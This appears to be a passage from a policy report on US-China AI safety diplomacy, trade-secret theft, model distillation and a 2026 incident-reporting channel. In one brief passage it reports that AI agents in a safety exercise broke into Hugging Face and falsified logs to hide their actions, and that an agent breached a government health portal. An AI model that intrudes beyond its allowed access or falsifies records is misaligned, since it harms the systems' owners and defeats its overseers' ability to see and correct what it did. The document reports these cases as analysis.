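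In a separate article on what testers should share, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method. But it wanted testers to withhold material such as datasets about chemical, biological or cyber weapons and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. If members follow this advice, Chinese engineers can still read the general methods, but they miss the discussion behind them, any private test results, and the chance to influence practices that may later become international standards.

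### China's answer to the safety institutes

China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at an official side event of the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since at least the late 2010s. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley Park, a group of well-connected experts began to press for a Chinese one.

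Several organisations competed for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national body. The association brought existing institutions together in a network, so the government did not have to choose between the competitors. The network includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The association's public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who said that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues could not determine its exact relationship with the government.

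The association's main function is to represent China abroad and advise its government. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by contrast, started with an annual budget of £50 million and had over 100 full-time staff. The association did not test frontier models itself, although some of its members did. Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps because the two versions were for different audiences.

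Singer and colleagues think that the government backed the association largely because it wanted a part in international discussions, while many of the experts involved were sincerely worried. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action humans were "going to be eliminated". Foreign governments can benefit from contact with such people even if Chinese leaders had mixed motives for promoting them. The same group may also have had some influence within China. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made domestic safety commitments similar to those Zhipu had accepted in Seoul.

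In Paris the association presented a document calling for the United Nations to be the central platform for AI governance and for national safety institutes to share best practices and discuss common risks. It proposed early warning thresholds for systems that could cause catastrophic or existential harm. The proposal went further than the Paris statement and was closer to the thresholds in the Seoul text, which China had not endorsed nine months earlier. The association does not speak for the Chinese government, so the document is better evidence of what Chinese experts wanted than of what Beijing would accept.

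Two of the association's requests would concern anyone guarding American secrets. It wanted the international community to keep "abreast of the potentially most advanced AI systems", most of which were American, and it wanted countries to exchange security research and technical tools. Neither request is sinister, and the American, British and other institutes had similar plans among themselves. But a Chinese institution could learn a good deal from detailed information about unreleased models, and in 2025 the association had no test results of its own to offer in return.

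The association's membership adds to the difficulty. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also provides testing services to the military industry and helps convert the products of military-civilian innovation. A foreign institute that shared a sensitive testing method with the association could not be sure the method would stay in civilian hands. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts what American organisations may supply to it without a licence. Singapore nevertheless worked with the academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The British institute had also contacted Chinese organisations. Members of the network could evidently deal with China individually on matters they judged safe.

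### A Chinese plan and a proposed organisation

On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wanted to base there. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The same day China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which called for international cooperation on infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries. It also urged governments to build systems for testing AI risks and to share information about threats.

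Xi promoted the organisation again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea that November. It was still a proposal, and China had given few details about how members would vote or who would pay. Those details matter because an organisation can admit every country and still follow the wishes of the government that pays for its staff and prepares its agenda.

The Chinese claim to be more inclusive has some basis. The testing network has one African member and none from Latin America or the Middle East. The state-run China Daily also used the American refusal to sign at the Paris summit to present Xi's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative as increasingly relevant to "promoting AI growth for good and for all". But China stayed out of the Seoul Ministerial Statement even though it had a wide range of signatories. China has been readier to sign texts about access and development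 than texts about thresholds for dangerous models.

American officials worried more about Chinese influence in these forums than about theft through them. Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and called on the United States to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. An organisation based in Shanghai could strengthen that influence, especially if it helped poorer countries adopt Chinese models and data centres. Vance's warning about dependence on foreign equipment applies much better to this possibility than to the Paris statement. Espionage against American AI companies would be a lesser concern in such a programme, since technology would mostly flow out of China.

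### The United Nations scientific panel

The United Nations offered a forum that neither country controlled. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's job is to summarise existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI. It cannot set rules, and its mandate excludes military uses. China supported the panel, in line with its view that the United Nations should lead on AI governance.

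The United States opposed the United Nations panel on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and most American allies voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach by the United Nations.

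The American objection was about who should have authority over AI, and fear of spying can explain little of it. The panel's experts summarise existing research, which does not require access to anyone's model weights, and the panel has no right to inspect companies. It also cannot make rules, so it is a modest threat to that authority, though its findings could give other governments grounds to demand more from American companies. Days after the vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which created no new body with the standing to assess American companies.

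## Theft, copying and secrecy, 2024 to 2026

When Vance told the Paris summit that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI, American prosecutors had already charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's AI secrets while starting a business in China. A jury later convicted him of theft and economic espionage, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions. During 2026, American companies and agencies complained mostly about distillation, which lets a competitor copy some of a model's skill without getting its weights. The table grades the main claims as of late 2026.

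| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Linwei Ding stole Google's trade secrets | Proved in court; Ding is appealing |
| Ding meant the theft to benefit the Chinese government | US government allegation; the judge found too little evidence, and prosecutors are appealing |
| Three Chinese companies used false accounts to distil Claude | Company allegation |
| Six Chinese companies distilled American models on an industrial scale, and Beijing probably knew | US government allegation; Beijing denies it |
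| American hackers took trade secrets from Chinese technology companies | Chinese government allegation |
| A state will steal the weights of a frontier model | Fear |
| Chinese AI experts will give away secrets while visiting the United States | Fear |

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains AI models. He was arrested in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft, as Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret he was accused of stealing.

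According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that Ding copied confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began founding his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

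The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They would have helped a company build a better data centre, but nobody could have used them to run one of Google's models. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. In its announcement, the Justice Department cited only "more than two thousand pages", a figure that may leave out pages without trade secrets.

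The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August.

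Under American law, a theft can count as economic espionage even if no foreign government sponsored it, as Chhabria noted when he refused to dismiss the charges before trial, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls. They showed that he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023 and wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he had finished copying the files by then, and the judge did not think these plans showed what he had intended months earlier. Chhabria wrote that the later evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also saw no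 sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state.

At the sentencing on 1 September, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* that prosecutors had asked for nearly six years. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

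The result fits neither government's account very well. After the jury's verdict, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", but the judge later found that prosecutors had not proved this. China's commerce ministry said in October that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding, who founded the Shanghai AI company Zhisuan, did steal secrets from Google, but there is little sign that the company contributed much to Chinese AI.

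The ministry was responding to sanctions that the US State Department had imposed the day before on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department used a 2022 law against the theft of American intellectual property, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). It said MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Officials can impose such sanctions without a trial, so the claim about MiraclePlus remains an allegation even though a jury has convicted Ding.

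Ding's case is also weak evidence for keeping China out of safety talks. He had access to the files because Google employed him, and he had copied them all by April 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit.

### Guarding model weights

Model weights would be much more valuable to steal than Ding's files. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government about how to protect them. The researchers found 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The researchers also sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and matched each category with a level of security.

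| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND concentrated on weights because stealing them lets a thief avoid most of the cost of developing a model. It cited estimates that OpenAI had spent $78 million to train GPT-4, while anyone with the weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). But a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and a company can watch for transfers of that size. The model's architecture, or basic design, is small enough for an engineer to remember. A visiting delegate could therefore learn a useful design idea at a meeting, but would have to break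 into a computer system to get the weights.

The researchers urged companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people use them, watch for disloyal employees, and hire outside experts to try to break in. Even so, they thought it was not yet feasible to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and estimated that the necessary defences might take about five years to develop. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but stressed that companies do not publish this information. If he was roughly right, a state that badly wanted the weights would have better ways to get them than through a safety meeting.

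State theft of frontier weights is still a fear, and neither Ding's prosecutors nor the companies that complain of distillation claim that it has happened. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, of a permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had given its model to approved researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These leaks are a better argument for caution in joint testing than Ding's case, because they happened after companies had let outsiders hold copies. Testers who only send questions to a model and read its answers cannot leak its weights in this way.

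### How distillation works

Distillation exploits the fact that a model's answers also carry information. A developer who wants to improve a model at mathematics, for example, collects mathematical problems and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. She discards answers that are wrong or repetitive and may translate or rewrite the rest. This gives her a list of questions with good answers.

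Next the developer trains her own model, the student, on this list. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability. Suppose the next word in the teacher's answer is "therefore", and the student had given it a probability of 5 percent. The training program adjusts the student's weights slightly to raise this probability, and does the same for every other token in the teacher's answers. (Mathematically, it reduces the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities.) Afterwards the student tends to solve new problems of the same kind in the way the teacher would. Finally, she tests the student on questions that were not on the list.

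Shortly before the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. One was a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated these with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with about 72 billion weights. The researchers published this themselves, so this report does not grade it as an allegation. But it was a university project, so it is weak evidence of whether companies were doing the same in secret.

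Other documents describe more systematic work. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appealed to developers short of computing power because they could ask one expensive question and reuse the answer as often as they liked.

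A developer can also use the teacher to score the student's answers. The student writes several answers to a problem, and the training program makes it more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. The student can therefore train on problems that the teacher never solved for it.

Distillation passes on only what the teacher's answers demonstrate. The student may learn how to lay out a proof or repair code, but it learns little about subjects the questions did not cover. The developer does not obtain the teacher's weights, its training data or the design of the data centre that produced it. Reuters noted that the process cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The student also has to be fairly capable already. The 10,750 examples were a tiny amount compared with the text Alibaba had used to train Qwen2.5-72B, so they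 only refined a model that was already strong. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A thorough joint safety test of an unreleased model could easily produce 5,000 answers, which would give a partner who kept them the raw material for distillation. The answers would be most useful if the test covered a valuable skill such as programming, and much less useful if it only recorded which dangerous requests the model refused. Partners planning a joint test therefore have to decide who may keep the answers as well as who may access the model.

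### From company complaints to a government advisory

Anthropic published the most detailed company disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar accusations.

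Anthropic said the companies had concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as programming and using software tools. It said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, and had used it to score answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, this shift is hard to explain as ordinary use.

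Anthropic said that it had traced each campaign with high confidence through technical records, in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers. It published totals and descriptions but not the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls on chips. In the same post, it argued that distillation makes these controls more necessary because copying on this scale also requires advanced chips. Reuters, by contrast, wrote that distillation could make the controls less effective by letting Chinese developers draw on American models. Both can be true, since distilling a skill may require fewer chips than developing it but still require many.

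The White House made its accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation in April, turning a complaint between companies into a dispute between governments. It also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

In July officials from the US Commerce Department raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. They warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting where the conduct was theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. No Chinese participant has given a public account of the exchange.

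The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further on 8 September. (The NSA is the American electronic spying agency, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency.) The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu AI. They claimed that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, and alleged that the companies had hidden their identity by using resellers and many separate accounts. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had accepted the safety commitments in Seoul, so the companies accused included the Chinese developer with the clearest record of joining international safety work.

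The agencies wrote that all this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts usually reserve "likely" for a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. Saying that the government knew is also a weaker charge than saying that it directed the activity. The Reuters review supports this distinction to some extent, because in the documents it covered, the Chinese government encouraged distillation but did not tell anyone to distil American models. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a policy for AI in manufacturing that supported distillation for industrial uses. A government with such a policy probably knows roughly what its leading developers do, but encouraging factories to use small, cheap models does not amount to ordering anyone to open false accounts.

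Part of the advisory cannot be right as written. It says that DeepSeek drew data from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they gave. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors do not refute the main accusation, and older models on the DeepSeek list, such as GPT-4o, do fit the dates, but the errors are a good reason not to rely on the advisory alone for the details.

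The claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development is also uncertain. The agencies inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of requests is a poor measure of what a company gained from them. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic attributed less than 1 percent of the exchanges it counted to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had most impressed people abroad. That figure covers only one American model, and DeepSeek may have relied more on others.

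US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was less alarmed than the agencies, which warned in their advisory of a threat to American technological leadership. The same day, he told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". A developer that only imitates a stronger model will find it hard to overtake that model, but "never" is too strong, because a company that catches up cheaply can spend the savings on its own research.

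The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied the next day. According to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), its spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", and the ministry told the United States not to make unfounded accusations. This general denial is hard to reconcile with reports that Chinese officials had defended the technique in Chengdu. It also does not address the published papers in which Chinese researchers openly describe training on American models' answers. The ministry would have had a stronger case if it had distinguished this open research from the use of false accounts.

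### Theft, espionage or broken terms

Reporters and officials often describe distillation as theft, but the legal position is much less clear. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three companies of violating "corporate law", but in its post Anthropic referred to its own terms of service and regional restrictions. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. A customer who breaks such terms can lose the account and may face a lawsuit, but breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. Reuters stated that distillation is not illegal, and American developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

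The legal position can depend on how a company obtains the answers. American trade secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret, but it allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works. A company that buys answers under its own name and studies them looks much like an ordinary reverse engineer. One that opens thousands of accounts under false names has misrepresented itself, and may have committed fraud even if it obtained no trade secret.

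It is also unclear whether there was a secret to take. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models' answers to millions of customers, so a single answer is hardly confidential. Companies have a better case that the reasoning a model produces before it answers is secret, since they often hide some or all of it from customers. Anthropic accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If a court accepted hidden reasoning as a trade secret, trying to extract it through false accounts would come close to industrial espionage.

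Economic espionage under American law would be even harder to prove. Prosecutors would need evidence that the people who sent the questions knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding's prosecutors had an application he had written to a government talent programme, and even that evidence failed because he wrote it too late. A finding that Beijing was "likely" aware would not establish what a company's engineers intended.

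The choice of words affects diplomacy as well as lawsuits. The Chinese officials in Chengdu left open the possibility of acting against intellectual property theft, so the Americans could have asked them to act against false accounts and hidden identities. Chinese regulators would have found that conduct harder to defend than distillation itself, which their own government promotes. Chinese developers may also want a clearer line. One person told Reuters that some had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of answers begins.

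American defences against distillation can also hinder safety research. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar questions about one narrow skill, which an independent researcher testing a model's safety may also send. The company has tightened its checks on accounts for security research because distillers had often abused those accounts. In their advisory, the three agencies also told American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A Chinese researcher who unknowingly received altered answers might draw false conclusions about the model's safety. Researchers with an agreed testing arrangement would avoid this problem if the company knew who they were.

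Anthropic argues that distillation is itself a safety problem because the copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible, since a model trained on thousands of programming answers gets few examples of refusals. But Chinese developers can add their own safeguards, and may do so more reliably if they know how American companies build theirs. If dangerous skills spread through distillation more easily than safeguards, American companies would serve their own interests by sharing some safety methods with the competitors they accuse, much as it served American interests for Soviet weapons to have good locks.

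### What China guards

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress in AI, and that the Americans might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. The second worry has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at American request. Beijing has not published any such instruction, so its scope is uncertain.

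China's AI secrets are mostly of a different kind from America's. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the frontier Chinese models known to outsiders are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. An American spy would gain nothing by stealing those. The developers keep much of their training data, their unpublished methods and their plans secret, and their engineers remember a good part of this information. Limiting engineers' travel protects what they know better than stronger data-centre security would.

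The Chinese government also restricts exports of some software. Since August 2020, companies have needed its permission to export certain algorithms for personalised recommendations. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok, which the Trump administration was then trying to force. China therefore uses the same kind of control that its officials object to in American policy, although the American chip controls have affected far more of the AI industry.

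China also accuses the United States of hacking. In December 2024 its national cyber emergency response centre said that American attackers had stolen trade secrets from a Chinese materials research institute and a large technology company in the energy sector. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time. Both are government allegations, and neither concerns the secrets of a frontier AI developer. There is better support for the general suspicion in documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which the New York Times and Der Spiegel used in 2014 to report that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. American officials have long said that their agencies do not steal trade secrets to help American companies compete, but that still allows them to spy on a Chinese company for national security reasons. Since both governments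 regard frontier AI as a matter of national security, a Chinese AI developer has little reason to feel reassured.

These precautions hinder safety talks. If the engineers who train Chinese models cannot easily travel to the United States, American hosts will meet more diplomats and fewer people who can answer technical questions. Hart complained of such delegations, although the meetings she described took place before the reported travel advice. Meeting in China or a third country would avoid some difficulty for the Chinese side, but American companies would then have to decide which of their engineers could safely go.

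## The US-China warning channel and the spying allegations of 2026

The United States and China returned to official AI talks in 2026 despite the accusations of theft and copying. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and create an incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. The talks continued that autumn while the United States tightened its chip controls again. During the same period, reports emerged that American officials suspected that a businesswoman close to the head of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, was working for Chinese intelligence.

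### Why Washington came back

In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on governing AI. They wanted to go faster because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. But the White House was already changing its mind because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which people in American industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the newspaper that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing that month. One senior official said the White House wanted to open a conversation but had not decided how formal the channel should be.

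At the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (2026) that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices. He said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". CNBC reported that the two countries had unveiled this protocol, but Bessent described it as something they had yet to write. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, specialists described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Four months later, Bessent was still proposing the basic idea of an alert system.

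According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. But the discussions began before May, so the conference cannot explain them. The alarm over Mythos fits the dates better, although the evidence for it comes mainly from American officials, who would rather appear prudent than afraid of losing.

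Security breaches gave both governments a more practical reason to talk that summer. In July, nearly 700 AI agents, programs in which a model takes a series of actions by itself, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents used OpenAI models in a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

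The Australian case is the better argument for a warning line between governments because the intrusion crossed a border. A government that finds an intruder in its health records may well suspect a foreign intelligence service. If an American agent entered a Chinese system by accident, an early call from Washington could keep Chinese officials from treating the intrusion as an attack.

Both cases involved an American company's models, so the United States would have had more to report than China that summer. Bessent seemed to overlook this in November, when he told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He cannot be right about every attack, because the operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic blamed on Beijing had also used an American model, Claude.

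### The proposal of 20 September

At the start of September, just after American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. About a week later, he was more conciliatory in a statement to Axios, which the Chinese news site Guancha summarised. He offered to discuss how to avoid shared risks and keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart, and expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so neither country could easily claim that the agenda singled out its companies.

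The delegations met on 20 September at the Manhattan headquarters of JPMorgan, which lent the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang led the Chinese side. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He described this as a means of communication, well short of a treaty, and said that more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" was very important.

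Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. The Americans had taken the same position in Geneva in 2024, but this time China accepted an agreement. Beijing is not known to have explained the change, but it probably helped that the New York talks also covered other subjects from which China stood to gain. The two governments extended a tariff truce, due to expire on 10 November, by two months and planned to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Bessent's proposal also required little of China, since a duty to report accidents would not stop any Chinese company from building a model.

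The two governments initially gave different accounts of the meeting. Li called it "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The state news agency listed AI among the topics but did not mention the American proposal. Bessent, however, told CNBC that both sides had already agreed to open an incident line and that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV (凤凰卫视) in *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Stanciuc reported the same day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted and that the two sides had set no date or place. China confirmed the channel five days later, so Bessent had announced a real agreement early.

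### Two texts for one agreement

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet late on the final evening, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
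| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" |

The passages are almost identical in substance. The governments promised to exchange views, which is only coordination. Running a warning line together would be a modest form of collaboration. The governments did not promise to test models jointly or to limit what companies may build.

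The difference in vocabulary comes from Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial" and calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use this term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. *Urgent* (2026), the first bulletin on the agreement from the state news agency Xinhua, also used "AI". The White House therefore seems to have mistaken a polite response for agreement, or to have presented it as agreement.

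This report uses "AI" for both terms. The choice of word changes little for now, since the Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could later argue that no "SI incident" had ever happened.

China's Commerce Ministry said on 28 September that the AI dialogue was part of the existing trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said they had held the first session during the talks in New York and Washington, though officials had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva before this arrangement. It expected the next session before the end of November.

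Putting AI under the trade talks lets Bessent and He, who meet often and have their presidents' trust, quickly settle what a separate AI delegation might debate for months. But trade officials would need engineers to advise them on whether an AI agent's behaviour is dangerous. A breakdown over tariffs or rare earths could also disrupt the AI dialogue.

Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody knew what kind of notice each side would give the other. The specialists VOA interviewed set the threshold at different levels. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments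 to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The breach of the Australian health portal would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Bessent's phrase, "a national security event", could fit either threshold.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government can report an accident without admitting hostile intent, though it may be embarrassed. It is unlikely to give notice of an attack it ordered, so in the case of deliberate attacks, governments would mostly use the line to warn about criminals or to issue denials. Sisson thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. In the September agreement, the two governments also promised to speed up their work on military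 crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise their officials might learn of an accident from the press. He also thought each government would need some technical staff, perhaps in its existing safety institutions. China's AI safety association appeared to have no dedicated staff in 2025, so it would need to add some before it could take on this role.

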